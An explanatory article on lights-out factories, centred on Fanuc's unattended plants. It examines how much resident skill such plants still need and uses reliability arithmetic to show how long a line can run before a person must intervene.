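# Lights-out factories and whether production can run without skilled people on site

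## What a lights-out factory is and which work it removes

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a plant or a section of a plant that can produce for a stated time with nobody on the production floor. It gets its name because an empty hall can run without lighting. Often it can also run without heating or air conditioning. The main attraction is the saving in labour, which the British engineering research organisation TWI puts at 30% to 60% of a product's manufacturing cost in *What is and why operate a lights out factory*. TWI adds that few companies have achieved lights-out production, perhaps because people are still the best at solving problems as they arise.

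The stated time is part of the definition. A machine shop that runs empty from six in the evening until two in the morning meets the definition, and so does a plant that runs empty for a month. A claim about a lights-out factory therefore means little without the length of the unattended run, which is the time a line produces between one human intervention and the next.

Definitions in use are looser than this. *Lights-out factory*, a page by the German automation equipment maker Siemens, uses both "minimal human activity" and "zero human intervention onsite" in the same sentence, although minimal activity is more than zero. The trade magazine Assembly offers a "pure definition", a fully automated facility in which human hands never touch the product. This definition doesn't limit the number of people on site, so a hundred technicians could work on the floor as long as they touched only the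 machines. Assembly also reports that lights-out is commonly taken to mean that a factory has no operators, though other staff are still present.

### Four meanings of "lights-out"

The weakest lights-out claim is that a single cell runs unattended. A cell is a small group of machines, such as a computer-controlled machine tool and the robot that loads it. People may still be working a few metres away. Siemens says such cells are more common than whole lights-out factories. For manufacturers with many product variants, it recommends a "lights-sparse" floor, where only particular areas run unattended. The chainsaw maker STIHL has something like this on a large scale in Virginia. Assembly magazine describes a 60,000-square-foot guide-bar plant there, inside a bigger facility, where machines do everything from stamping to packaging.

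A larger claim is that a factory can run a whole shift empty, with nobody on the floor at night or over the weekend. A day crew fills the racks, removes finished parts and repairs whatever broke. *Lights-out Manufacturing*, a guide by Tractian, which sells machine-monitoring equipment, reports that most lights-out production takes this form. General Motors planned an empty third shift for an axle plant in the 1980s.

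An empty floor means that nobody works among the machines at any hour of normal production. Reports often suggest that a factory has an empty floor when their evidence covers only an empty shift. People's Daily's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026) describes a Chinese "dark factory" at ten at night, with driverless vehicles carrying parts to more than ten large machining centres and hardly a person in sight. A night visit cannot establish whether people work on the floor during the day, and the article does not describe the floor as completely empty even at night.

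The strongest claim is that a plant has no resident skill. Resident skill is the ability to set up, maintain, diagnose and repair the equipment, held by people who work at the plant. A plant with an empty floor may still have it, because the mechanics may be in a workshop next door. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc's factory can run untended for up to 30 days, according to an estimate in Machine Design's *Barely There*, but Assembly reports that the company keeps people there for maintenance and in case of trouble. Conversely, a plant may have workers on the floor all day but very little resident skill, if those workers only load machines and the equipment maker sends someone for everything else.

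### The work people do in a factory

A factory needs many kinds of human work, and automation replaces some more than others. The table lists the kinds of work roughly in order, from handling a single part to designing the next line.

| Work | What it consists of | Does "lights-out" usually cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Putting material into the machines and taking finished parts out | Yes, during the run; people often fill the racks beforehand |
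| Operating | Starting, watching and adjusting the process | Yes |
| Inspecting | Measuring parts and rejecting bad ones | Often, though some plants keep people for the final check |
| Clearing minor stoppages | Resetting a machine after a misfed part or a failed sensor reading, with no repair | Only where the machine can recover by itself |
| Changeover | Switching the line to another product: tools, fixtures, programs, first-piece checks | Sometimes, between products the line already knows |
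| Preventive and predictive maintenance | Servicing on a schedule, or when data suggest a coming fault | No |
| Corrective repair | Finding and mending a fault after it occurs | No |
| Improving the line | Removing the causes of repeated stops, raising speed or quality | No |
| Designing the next line | Choosing the process, the machines and the layout | No |

A factory is usually called lights-out when it automates loading, operating and much of the inspection. Assembly reports that a General Electric light bulb factory in Virginia had lines that made more than 10,000 units an hour with no human involvement "other than maintaining the machines". That maintenance includes much of the work listed in the table.

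Accounts of the Philips shaver plant at Drachten in the Netherlands show how easily a description can omit this work. *Assembly* mentions only several quality specialists at the end of the line. *A oscuras y sin empleados*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta, counts nine people beside 128 robots and says they audit finished shavers, step in when a robot arm fails or needs calibration, and reprogram the lines for a new model. La Gaceta is a distant source for a Dutch factory, but if its list is right, those nine people are the plant's skilled on-site staff, and calling them quality specialists leaves out the work that keeps the robots running.

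Oil refineries removed operators earlier than most industries. *Forces of Production*, by the historian David Noble, reports that US refineries had 113,800 production workers in 1947 and 81,900 in 1964, with nearly all of the fall coming after 1957, as refiners adopted computer control. Total employment fell from 145,800 to 113,900, so the number of other staff, including technicians and supervisors, was 32,000 in both years. Maintenance jobs were cut too, and machinists, pipefitters and welders were among the trades that lost most. When operators went on strike in the early 1960s, companies found that supervisors could run the plants without them, and Shell's Houston refinery kept close to full output in 1962. It could run without its usual operators because people who understood the process were still on site.

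### Measuring an unattended plant

Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is running time divided by the number of failures. A machine that runs for 1,000 hours and breaks down ten times has an MTBF of 100 hours. Mean time to repair, or MTTR, is the average time from a breakdown until the machine runs again; if the ten breakdowns cost 20 hours in all, it is 2 hours. Availability is the share of time in which the machine can produce:

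availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR) = 100 / (100 + 2) ≈ 98%

If the repairer goes home and every fault waits eight hours for the day shift, the time to repair, counted from breakdown to restart, rises to 10 hours. Availability then drops to 100/110, or about 91%, even though the machine is the same.

High availability also does not guarantee a long unattended run. A machine that runs for an average of 19 hours before failing and takes one hour to repair has an availability of 95%. A machine that runs for an average of 190 hours and takes ten hours to repair has the same availability. If failures come at random, the first machine will stop during more than half of 16-hour nights, and the second during about one in twelve.

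The automation rate is the share of process steps that machines do, so a process with 90 of its 100 steps automated has a rate of 90%. A paper by the Government of Canada (1965) used nearly the same ratio, automatic operations over total operations, and called it the degree of mechanization. The rate does not measure the share of labour removed or the share of time a factory runs without people. In the early 1920s, engineers at A. O. Smith in Milwaukee built a plant for car frames whose machines carried out more than 500 operations and finished a frame every eight seconds. The plant still had a crew, of 180 operators according to Assembly and only 75 men according to Time magazine. On either count, output per person was far higher than in manual production, which took 2,000 people to make less than a third as many frames.

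A buffer is a stock of parts, tools or unfinished work that lets a line keep running without a delivery, or while a neighbouring station is down. McGeough (2025), in *D.T.N. Williamson*, describes a British machining system of the 1960s with a rack of 72 pairs of pallets for each machine. At four pairs an hour, a full rack would let a machine run for up to 18 hours, though a broken spindle could stop it sooner.

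Resident skill is harder to measure, because a headcount doesn't show what each person can do. If only one of a plant's nine technicians can reprogram the robots, no one can do it while that person is on holiday. Managers may not know the plant relies on some skills until the engineer who has them leaves. The consultancy EY describes engineers who walk the floor and solve problems with "undocumented, experience-based skills".

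### From the automatic factory to the unattended night shift

In November 1946 the American magazine *Fortune* ran a long colour feature on the "Automatic Factory". According to Noble, its centrepiece was "Machines Without Men", a proposal by Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown, two Canadians who had worked on wartime radar. They imagined a shop floor "barren of men", with sensors and computers guiding the machines, but even this early vision kept a few highly skilled technicians on site in central control booths. The word "automation" came from the Ford executive Del Harder, in 1947 according to Noble and at a conference of Ford engineers in 1946 according to Time's *The Economy*. Harder meant something more modest, mainly devices to move work from one machine to the next. Infostory's *The Rise of The Machines, 1947* (2013) reproduces a passage by the historian David Hounshell that gives Ford's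 rule for buying them. A device had to cost less than $3,000 and pay for itself in a year, so in practice it had to eliminate at least one worker. By October 1948 Ford had approved some 500 devices for $3 million and expected them to remove a thousand jobs, or one job for every $3,000. Repair got less attention. A 1950s essay in the Marxists Internet Archive listed "self-repairing" machines among the features of the automatic factory that nobody had yet developed, and treated them as only an engineering problem.

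Ford's equipment suited long runs of one product. Most metalworking shops made small batches on general-purpose machines, and they were short of people to run them. EBSCO's history of numerical control, the guidance of machine tools by coded instructions, notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had warned as early as 1947 that the supply of skilled machinists was running out. According to TWI, the first step towards unattended work was to load machines at the end of the day shift and leave them to finish. In 1967 Theo Williamson, an engineer at Molins, a British maker of cigarette machinery, presented a more ambitious plan named System 24. As McGeough describes it, semi-skilled workers would follow a computer's instructions to clamp metal blanks onto pallets during an eight-hour day shift. A conveyor would store the pallets in racks and carry them to the machine tools through a 16-hour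 night with nobody in attendance. Williamson's team expected failures to take up to 5% of the time, and the software would rearrange the work around a broken machine until someone mended it. These were design figures, and Molins effectively stopped the work in 1969, about six to eight months short of completion, though it finished one system for IBM in 1972. Whitney's (2004) lecture on these flexible manufacturing systems records that other firms had similar ideas, including Cincinnati Milacron and Kearney & Trecker in the United States. According to McGeough, Hewlett-Packard ran two flexible manufacturing systems around the clock for almost 20 years, until 1990, but this doesn't show how many of those hours were unattended.

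### The question of resident skill

System 24 would have run with nobody in the hall for two-thirds of the day, but it would still have needed setters to fill the racks, programmers to prepare the tapes, and someone to repair overnight failures in the morning. Williamson needed fewer skilled machine operators because he moved much of their skill into programs and the design of the machines. This made the people who wrote the programs and understood the machines harder to do without.

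Later plants run unattended for longer, and some of the skill they rely on has moved off site to equipment makers, whose specialists monitor customers' machines remotely. Counting the people on the floor therefore does not show whether a plant needs little skill or depends on skilled people next door or in another country. An assessment of any lights-out factory needs to establish whether it can run without skilled people on site, for how long, and whose skill it depends on during that time.

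## How Fanuc runs its factories unattended

Fanuc makes industrial robots, and the motors and computer controls that drive machine tools. It began as a numerical-control team at the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu and became a separate company in 1972. Its headquarters, research laboratories and many of its plants are together in Oshino, a village near Mount Fuji. When a robot stalls in one of these plants, the engineers who designed it may be in the next building, an advantage few other manufacturers have.

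Fanuc also has a commercial interest in how people see its plants. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021), Shinichi Tanzawa, president of Fanuc Europe, said the company uses its own products in its factories to prove what they can do. Independent descriptions are scarce, and most of the detail below comes from Fanuc or from people who worked with it. BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek report that the company rarely lets outsiders in.

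### The night shift at the Fuji factory

Fanuc completed its Fuji factory in 1980. The founder, Seiuemon Inaba, described it at 89 in *日本の工作機械を築いた人々*, an interview published by the Tokyo chapter of the Society of Manufacturing Engineers. Robots loaded and unloaded the machine tools, and the machining cells changed their own tools and cleared away metal chips. One automated warehouse held raw material and another held finished parts, and driverless carriers ran between the warehouses and the cells. The factory made 450 kinds of part in batches of five to 20.

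By day, one worker looked after five machining cells. At night the cells ran unattended, with one person in a central control room. The cells produced as much at night as by day, so Inaba estimated that each worker accounted for the output of ten machines and the factory needed a fifth of the usual workforce. Fanuc was running the kind of unattended shift that Williamson had only planned for System 24.

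*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes what must be the same plant. It cost $38 million, opened in January 1981 and ran unattended for one or two of its three daily shifts. Fanuc expected to need 100 "supervisory personnel" for a first-year output of $70 million, and 200 people for $300 million a year five years later. Some of those people probably did more than supervise. Two years after the plant opened, *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) reported large numbers of robots assembling motors in a new factory. Before that, people must have done much of the assembly during the day, using parts the machines had cut overnight.

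It is unclear how well the plant did. Freitas and Merkle report second-hand that it failed economically, shut down, and was "reborn" in April 1998. Inaba, who as founder was hardly neutral, presented it as a success, and the company chronology printed with his interview lists neither a closure nor a reopening in 1998.

Inaba, however, told his interviewer that it was a mistake to see removing every worker as the purpose of factory automation. He thought it was technically impossible in a machining plant and would make no business sense even if it became possible, because removing each further worker costs more in equipment and makes the plant less flexible. His example was an East German system with its pallets fixed to a conveyor and the conveyor fixed to the machines. It could make only one kind of part and could not be adapted to a change of design. Inaba said his own robots started out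 as "overtime robots" and became "night-shift robots".

### From 24 hours to 720

Fanuc lengthened its unattended runs in three steps, according to Interempresas' *FANUC dyed yellow technology*, a Spanish trade report from before 2009. In the 1980s its machining systems could run unattended for 24 hours. Workers clamped each raw part into a fixture, which holds the part in an exact position while the machine cuts it. They then put the loaded fixtures on pallets and filled a store with them for the system to use through the night.

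In the 1990s Fanuc built taller stores that held more pallets, and unattended runs lengthened to 72 hours. *Introduction to FANUC CELL 60 and its application* (Lee, Ono and Lee, 1993) presents a case study of a system that already ran this long. A 72-hour run covers a weekend, which is 62 hours from six on Friday evening to eight on Monday morning.

But longer runs needed more fixtures and more labour to load them, so the plant had moved much of the work from the night to the day. If one loaded pallet keeps a machine busy for an hour, a 72-hour run takes 72 loaded pallets per machine, and somebody has to clamp all those parts before the run begins.

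Fanuc gave this clamping work to robots in its third generation, the Robot Cell. A camera finds a part lying at random on a pallet, and the robot picks it up with a motorized hand that controls how wide it opens and how hard it grips. Castings vary slightly, so a three-dimensional sensor measures how the part sits in the hand, and the robot corrects for the difference. The robot then pushes the part into the fixture with a controlled force, as a machinist would. The store can now hold loose castings, and the same few fixtures can be reused for the whole run. Interempresas gives the result as 720 hours a month without an operator, or 24 hours a day for 30 days.

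Kusuda (2008) argues in *Direct input and output system* that writers on Fanuc's unmanned factory had concentrated on the intelligent robots and overlooked the handling system that kept them supplied. Tetsuro Mori of the Japanese company Seibu Electric, who also coined the word "mechatronics", created this direct input-output system, and Fanuc used the idea throughout its production facilities. Kusuda relied on an interview with Mori, who may have overstated his own system's importance, but the arithmetic supports the claim. At ten minutes a part, one machine would use 4,320 castings in 720 hours, so a month-long run needs that many within reach of the machine and space for the finished parts.

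### The claims of 30 days and 50 robots

Most popular accounts of Fanuc repeat that its robots build about 50 other robots every 24 hours and can run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. They usually cite "Fade to Black", an article by Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield that Business 2.0 magazine published in June 2003 and CNN Money carried online. Writers also cite it for the claim that Fanuc had been a lights-out factory since 2001. In another passage they often cite, Fanuc vice president Gary Zywiol says the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights. Zywiol was an executive of the American subsidiary, as Design World notes, so he was not necessarily closely involved in running the Japanese plants.

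The 30-day figure describes what the factory *can* do. The accounts that repeat it give no date for a 30-day run and no record of stops, so the figure does not establish that any line had run that long. Twenty years later, Machine Design attributed both numbers to "one estimate". In the same article, Jerry Perez, a manager at Fanuc's American company, described "robots making robots, robots making the motors" and traced the groundwork to the 1980s, but he did not say how long any unattended run lasted.

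Thirty days is also 720 hours, which suggests that the claim came from the machining concept. If so, it describes cells that cut parts, and popular accounts have extended it to a factory that assembles whole robots. Fanuc itself announced shorter runs in those years. Freitas and Merkle cite a June 2002 announcement of a robot cell that could machine unattended for 72 hours, and another from March 2003, three months before the magazine printed the 30-day figure, of a system that could machine around the clock for seven days. Seven days is still a long time to leave a machine tool alone, and the chance of getting through 30 depends on how often something stops.

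The figure of 50 robots a day is easier to believe, because it comes to about 1,500 a month and Interempresas later reported 2,500. But neither figure measures how many people were present. The same report, written by someone who had walked through the plant, lists 13 machining lines that worked without people and 1,180 robots in Fanuc's factories, alongside about 400 production employees.

### What happens during an unattended run

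Fanuc's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* gives the fullest description of a run. The plant, north-east of Tokyo, opened in September 2018 and makes components for robots. It covers about 40,000 square metres, more than any other Fanuc machining factory. Driverless vehicles link its receiving, machining, finishing and inspection stages.

Raw castings arrive in bins, lying at any angle. Robots pick them out one at a time, with an electromagnet or a vacuum hand depending on the material, and can change fingers to suit a part's shape. In the factories where Fanuc makes motor parts, an automated warehouse instead delivers the pieces to the lathes, and robots load them into the machines.

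The machining hall at Tsukuba has 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. The robots find, grip and load the parts much as Interempresas described for the Robot Cell.

Fanuc calls the prevention of minor stoppages the key to running this plant. If a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again instead of stopping to wait for a person. If the camera missed one part in 1,000, a machine that gets through 4,320 parts a month would stop about four times a month without a retry. With a retry as likely to succeed as the first attempt, it would stop about once in 19 years. Real retries help less than this, because a dirty lens or a misshapen casting will usually defeat the second attempt too. Yamafuji (2009), in *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots*, points out that a plant can automate all its direct production work and still need support staff to deal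 with trouble. He proposes that intelligent robots should learn to clear minor stoppages in particular.

Machining leaves sharp edges, called burrs, on parts. At Tsukuba, a large robot holds and turns each part while a small robot removes the burrs. The large robot replaces a fixture that people used to clamp parts into. Robots then feed the parts to a coordinate measuring machine, which checks their dimensions by locating points on their surfaces.

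Fanuc describes visual inspection and the inspection of screws as difficult to automate and as "ongoing challenges", even though it describes the factory as automated from input to output. Its account does not give the number of people who do this work. If the inspections can wait until the day shift, the machines can still run all night, but a fault that only a person can see may go unnoticed through hours of production. Industrial Automation India attributes near-zero defects at Fanuc to sensors that correct errors in real time, which is hard to reconcile with the inspection problems Fanuc itself lists.

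A conveyor takes the finished components to the robot factory next door. Assembly there is a separate problem because parts must fit each other as well as a fixture. Freitas and Merkle describe Fanuc's 1998 plant, where a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a 3D camera and six force sensors to correct position errors. Elsewhere in the factory, a distributed warehouse system supplied the automatic assembly of larger robots.

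### Four versions of the sheet metal factory

Fanuc makes the steel cabinets for its robot controllers in a factory at its headquarters. It has built or rebuilt this factory four times, and Fanuc's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes what went wrong with unusual frankness. The paper calls the first of these buildings, opened in 2000, the company's first attempt at full automation, so by Fanuc's own standard the celebrated 1981 plant was not fully automated.

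| Building | What held production back | What Fanuc changed |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1, 2000 | Cabinet making normally needs operators beside the machines | Robots took over cutting, bending, welding and painting |
| No. 2, 2011 | Inefficient handling of parts, minor stoppages and robot cable trouble, all known from No. 1 | New layout with storage and buffers; cameras built into the robots; motor-driven welding guns; a robot arm that suffered less cable trouble |
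| No. 3, 2016 | Defects that arose within the line | Checks on bending angles, on the welding and position of studs, and on the welds of cable clamps |
| No. 1 renewed, 2022 | Bottlenecks between processes, more cable trouble, and cleaning of the bending dies | More cutting machines, combined welding steps, wireless devices, automatic die cleaning |

In the first building, the robots could do each process, but the factory was poor at transferring parts from one process to the next. Each machine depended on the one before it, so a short halt at one soon stopped the next. The buffers in Building No. 2 reduced this dependence. If a bending machine has 20 minutes' worth of cut sheets waiting, the cutter can stop for ten minutes without stopping the bender.

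Once the line ran more steadily, Fanuc turned to quality. An operator who bends a sheet by hand may notice a wrong angle and put the sheet aside, but a robot passes it on to be welded and painted unless a sensor catches the error, which wastes that work too. Building No. 3 therefore needed instruments for things that a person might have checked in passing.

Cables were a problem for longer. A robot's cables bend every time the arm moves and eventually wear. Fanuc reports that the new arm in Building No. 2 "dramatically reduced" cable problems, but in 2022 the company was still switching to wireless devices to avoid them. Automatic die cleaning is more unusual because lights-out plants normally leave routine maintenance to people. Fanuc lists no comparable device for repair.

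Building No. 3 had 25% more capacity than before, and the renewed No. 1 has 40% more than No. 3. If the first figure is a comparison with No. 2, capacity per building rose by 75% in 11 years. Engineers spent 22 years studying stops and redesigning equipment to get this far, with a product as simple as a cabinet. Even so, Fanuc describes its aim for the newest building as long operation "with minimal staff".

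### Which plants run without people

Fanuc has about 20 factories, which vary widely in how automated they are. Fanuc's *Introduction of Factories* and the sheet metal account make it possible to sort them roughly.

| How Fanuc describes the work | Plants |
|---|---|
| All main processes automated | Servo amplifiers, which power the motors; sheet metal building No. 1 |
| Can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends | Machining factories at the headquarters and Tsukuba |
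| Workers and robots assemble together | Robodrill machining centres, Roboshot plastic moulding machines, Robocut wire-cutting machines |
| Many robots, with no statement about unmanned running | Computer controls, motors and motor parts, robots, pressing, die casting, moulding, painting |

In this list, Fanuc uses "unmanned" only for the machining factories. People still work in the plants that assemble complete machines. At the Roboshot and Robocut factories, workers put heavy parts together with collaborative robots, which can safely share a space with people. The Robodrill factory also uses collaborative robots to assemble spindles, but robots assemble its tool changers automatically.

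The robot factories belong in the last row. They are the plants that the phrase "robots building robots" refers to, but Fanuc mentions only that finished robots travel automatically to a test area and run through their tests there. It does not claim that these factories can run unattended for 30 days, or even for one night.

Fanuc also monitors and controls the temperature and humidity at Tsukuba, partly to protect workers from heatstroke, and it tracks light levels in its machining factories. Zywiol, by contrast, described a plant with the heating and air conditioning off. He spoke about 15 years before Tsukuba opened and may have meant another building, so his remark could have been accurate. But it is a poor guide to Fanuc's factories in general, where the climate has to suit the people who come in.

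The number of people who come in is harder to establish. Jonathan Tilley, a senior expert at the consultancy McKinsey, wrote in 2017 that only four workers per shift supervised the robots producing other robots at one plant in Oshino. His figure resembles a remark in the earlier Businessweek report quoted by BLDGBLOG, that "you might see four people" on a floor the size of a football field. That remark was a casual impression of how empty the floor looked. Tilley may have had separate evidence, but if his figure comes from the remark, it is not based on a count of staff. Either way, the four workers may not include the technicians who repair the robots or the engineers who improve the line.

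More recent statements are vaguer. In December 2021 Tanzawa said that Fanuc had more than 4,000 robots in its own factories and that "only a handful of people" worked in some of them. He gave no headcount for any plant, and the sheet metal account gives no number for its "minimal staff". Tanzawa said that most of the people in those factories are engineers who work behind the scenes and get an automatic alarm on their phones when a machine has a problem they need to deal with. Fanuc has removed most of the manual work from these factories but still keeps skilled people on site.

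## How long a line can run before someone must come

An unattended run ends when the line runs out of supplies, when something wears out, or when a machine halts and cannot restart itself. A planner can calculate the limits from supplies and wear before the day crew goes home. Halts are largely random, so the planner can only calculate the odds that the line will run all night.

### Supplies

A stock of parts lasts for a time that depends on how quickly the machine uses them:

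run time = parts in the buffer × cycle time

Cycle time is the time a machine takes to make one part. At 20 minutes a part, a machine makes three parts an hour, so a 720-hour run uses 2,160 blanks (unmachined pieces of metal).

If a station uses several supplies, whichever runs out first ends the run. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a test by the Korean robot maker Neuromeka, where they all work. A two-armed robot on a live production line inserted three cables into each electric motor and soldered them. It worked for 5 hours 10 minutes and made 108 motors, but a worker came every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and take finished motors away. The robot therefore ran unattended for about a quarter of an hour at a time, or five or six motors. An automatic feeder and a larger rack would lengthen the run even if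 the robot soldered no better.

### Wear

Cutting tools wear out long before the machines that hold them. Tool life is how long a tool can cut accurately. For unattended work, a machine tool carries duplicate tools in a magazine, a rack from which a mechanical arm can load the spindle. The machine's computer tracks each tool's cutting time, and the arm swaps in a duplicate when the tool reaches the end of its set life.

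Suppose a drill lasts 60 minutes of cutting and spends five minutes on each part. It can drill 12 parts, so a run of 2,160 parts needs 180 drills, plus duplicates of the other tools. The machine may run out of drills before blanks unless it can draw on a larger tool store. Some tools also break early, so the machine needs a way to detect a broken one.

Machinists used to do much of this detection. Vineyard and colleagues (1999), in *Failure rate distributions for flexible manufacturing systems*, point out that a skilled machinist watched for worn components while operating the machine and made small repairs. Flexible manufacturing systems removed the machinist and also worked the equipment harder. Vineyard and colleagues cite an estimate that such a system runs at least 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a traditional machine tool, so it wears four times as fast.

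A process can also drift out of tolerance before anything breaks. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002), the Connecticut plastics company ABA-PGT first left two moulding machines to run unattended in 1974. It gave up because the machines could not run for hours on end and still make gears precise enough to sell. It tried again after its president saw a more consistent generation of machines at a trade show in 1993.

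### The odds of a run without a halt

If a station halts at random, at a constant average rate of once per MTBF, its chance of running for T hours without a halt is e^(−T/MTBF), where e is about 2.718. The MTBF must include minor stoppages as well as breakdowns, because either can end an unattended run. The formula comes from dividing the run into n short intervals. The chance of a halt in any one interval is about T/(n × MTBF), so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − T/(n × MTBF))ⁿ, which approaches e^(−T/MTBF) as the intervals get shorter.

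In a series line each station passes its work to the next, so one halted station eventually stops them all. If N stations halt independently, their chances multiply:

chance of no halt in T hours = exp(−N × T / MTBF)

If each of the 100 stations on a line halts once in 1,000 hours, or about once in six weeks of non-stop running, the whole line halts every 10 hours on average. It has a 20% chance of running through a 16-hour night without halting and about a one in 500 chance of running through a 62-hour weekend. The chance of it running for 720 hours is exp(−72), which is effectively zero.

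For a line to have an even chance of running 720 hours without a halt, N × T / MTBF must equal 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Each station would then have to average about 104,000 hours between halts, or almost 12 years.

Formic, a company that supplies robots to manufacturers, gives the specified mean time between failures of Fanuc robots as 40,000 to 100,000 hours. A line of 100 robots at the top of that range would have a 49% chance of running for a month without a failure, if nothing else failed. But Formic also cites a survey in which 80% of failures had nothing to do with the robot. If that share applied here, each station would fail five times as often as its robot, and the chance would drop to about 3%.

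### Measured stoppage rates

Lines that handle loose parts can halt far more often than every 10 hours. Jammed part feeders are the most common cause of stoppages in automated assembly, according to Assembly, which gives the example of a system that makes 50 products a minute from five parts each, or 250 parts a minute. If five parts in 10,000 jam, the system stops every eight minutes. If a worker takes two minutes to restart it each time, it runs 80% of the time. If it were left unattended overnight, it would run for an average of eight minutes and then stay stopped until morning.

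Ford's Dagenham engine plant in east London provides a much larger set of measurements. Pan (2018), in *A Case Study on Modelling and Analysing Machine Breakdowns*, analysed a year of automatic records from 84 machines on a line for cylinder blocks. The records contain 293,989 failures, but many are false. If an engineer briefly starts a machine to test a repair, for example, the system may log another failure when it stops. Pan therefore discarded running times under five minutes, and the few over a week, which removed 29% to 67% of each machine's records.

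Even if two-thirds of the records were false, about 98,000 failures would remain, or one per machine every seven and a half hours, counting every hour of the year. The longest run by any machine was about 355 hours, less than half of a 720-hour run, and a gap in the monitoring may have inflated that figure. One machine never ran longer than about 33 hours. Ford had people beside this line, so it had less reason to eliminate small stops than a plant designed to run without people, but these machines still stopped far more often than once in 1,000 hours.

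Newer robots that learn movements from data can work for longer than those in earlier laboratory demonstrations, but claims about them often omit how frequently a person has to help. IIoT World (2026) reports that the Chinese company AGIBOT ran its G2 robot continuously for more than 140 hours, with a success rate above 99.9%. The robot loads tablets into test stations in a cycle of 19 to 20 seconds, so it would complete at least 25,200 cycles in 140 hours. At a success rate of exactly 99.9%, about 25 of those would fail, or one every five or six hours. Siemens says a humanoid robot in its own logistics operations moved 60 containers an hour, with more than eight hours of uptime and a success rate above 90%. At that rate, almost six moves an hour could fail.

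*Habilis-β* (2026), from Tommoro Robotics, proposes a more useful measure, the mean time between interventions, which counts each time a robot needs outside help. In the company's one-hour test, its humanoid averaged 137.4 seconds between interventions on a logistics task. That was three times as long as with the rival control model the company tested, but it still meant about 26 interventions an hour.

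### What automatic recovery adds

According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, many robot-cell failures take ten minutes or less to fix, and far fewer take one to three hours. If machines can clear a share r of their halts without help, the average time between halts that need a person rises from MTBF to MTBF/(1 − r).

With r at 99%, the 100-station line needs a person every 1,000 hours on average, instead of every 10. Its chance of running for 720 hours without one rises to exp(−0.72), or about 49%.

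| Length of run | No automatic recovery | Machines clear 90% of halts | Machines clear 99% of halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-hour night | 20% | 85% | 98% |
| 62-hour weekend | 0.2% | 54% | 94% |
| 720-hour month | Practically zero | 0.07% | 49% |

A line that clears 90% of its halts by itself can run unattended through most nights, but it would have to clear a much higher share to run for a month. Even if the feeder that jams every eight minutes cleared 99% of its jams, it would still need a person about every 13 hours.

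Fanuc's cameras try again when they fail to find a part, and the robot on the Korean motor line tries again when a cable sticks. A sensor under the motor measures the force as the cable goes in. If the force rises too high, the robot pulls the cable back by a random distance of 2.5 to 4 millimetres and retries. Kim and colleagues report that only two of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations failed. In both, the software registered the cable as in place too early, so the robot moved on without a retry and the cable later came loose. At that rate, a 720-hour run would produce about 280 bad connections.

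A recovery system also needs a rule for when to stop trying. *Recova* (2026) describes a robot whose software checks for trouble every ten seconds and limits each recovery attempt to 50 seconds. After two consecutive interventions on the same task, the software requests a new demonstration from a person.

Recovery rates in other settings show how demanding 99% is. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that automatic retries in a computing cluster restored only 4 of 21 interrupted training sessions. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) finds that autonomous bolting systems have no documented recovery path for four of five classes of fault. A misfed part is usually easier to handle than these failures, but an assembly line also has faults that no retry will fix.

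Removing the last few causes of human intervention can be expensive. Steve Ward, an IBM general manager, told The Wall Street Journal that the company had once expected to assemble printers with no people at all, until it found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money." IBM benefited more from designing products that were easier to assemble. Simpler assembly can also make the line halt less often.

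### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that stations halt independently, but a power dip or a bad batch of castings can stop several at once. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots worked side by side to collect training data, and some faults interrupted several of them at once. In five other incidents, something blocked recovery for 5 to 26 minutes. Four of these ended at 15:21, which suggests a common cause.

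If some faults stop several stations at once but each station's MTBF stays the same, a series line halts less often than the formula predicts. Shared faults do more damage in a plant that relies on spare machines, because the spares may fail at the same time as the machines they are meant to replace.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, so a machine is no more likely to halt after three weeks of work than after three hours. Pan found that successive running times were correlated in 75 of the 84 Ford machines. In most cases, short runs tended to follow short runs, so halts bunched together. For the same average number of halts, this bunching makes a month without a halt more likely than the formula predicts, but it also means more halts on the worst nights. Pan cites simulations by Altiok and Melamed in which models without bunching overestimated a factory's performance, although another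 researcher, Nielsen, doubts that the effect is so large.

Wear makes the failure rate rise with use. Vineyard and colleagues recorded every failure in an American flexible manufacturing system for five months and sorted them into six types, including hydraulic and human. They found that mechanical components often wear gradually, while electronic ones often fail without warning. Repairing one type of failure could also cause another. A freshly serviced line may therefore do better than the formula predicts in its first week and worse in its fourth, unless the service introduced a fault.

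Buffers between stations also help keep a line running, but only through short halts like those in Fanuc's sheet metal factory. If a station has to wait eight hours for a technician, a buffer that holds 20 minutes of work keeps the next station running for only the first 20 minutes.

### Series lines and parallel cells

A plant can keep one stopped machine from halting the others by giving each machine a complete job. ABA-PGT had 14 moulding machines that made gears overnight and dropped them into boxes on conveyor belts. If one machine stopped, the other 13 could carry on. Fanuc's machining cells and the servers in a sealed data centre have the same advantage.

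In a group of parallel cells that nobody repairs, the share still working after t hours is on average exp(−t/MTBF). Averaged over a run of T hours, the output as a share of full output is:

average output = (MTBF/T) × (1 − exp(−T/MTBF))

If a machine has a constant failure rate and its mean time between failures (MTBF) equals the length of the run, the chance that it fails before the run ends is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Of 100 independent cells with an MTBF of 720 hours, about 37 would still be working at the end of a 720-hour run. A line of 100 such stations in series would halt after an average of 7.2 hours and make about 1% of its full output.

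Parallel cells can therefore sustain a long run with far less reliable equipment, but each cell must have all the tools and programs for its job. This is practical for a moulded gear or a machined casting. A product with hundreds of parts would need hundreds of feeders in every cell, so assembly plants usually divide the work among stations. A line can still use parallel machines at its busiest stations, as Ford's does.

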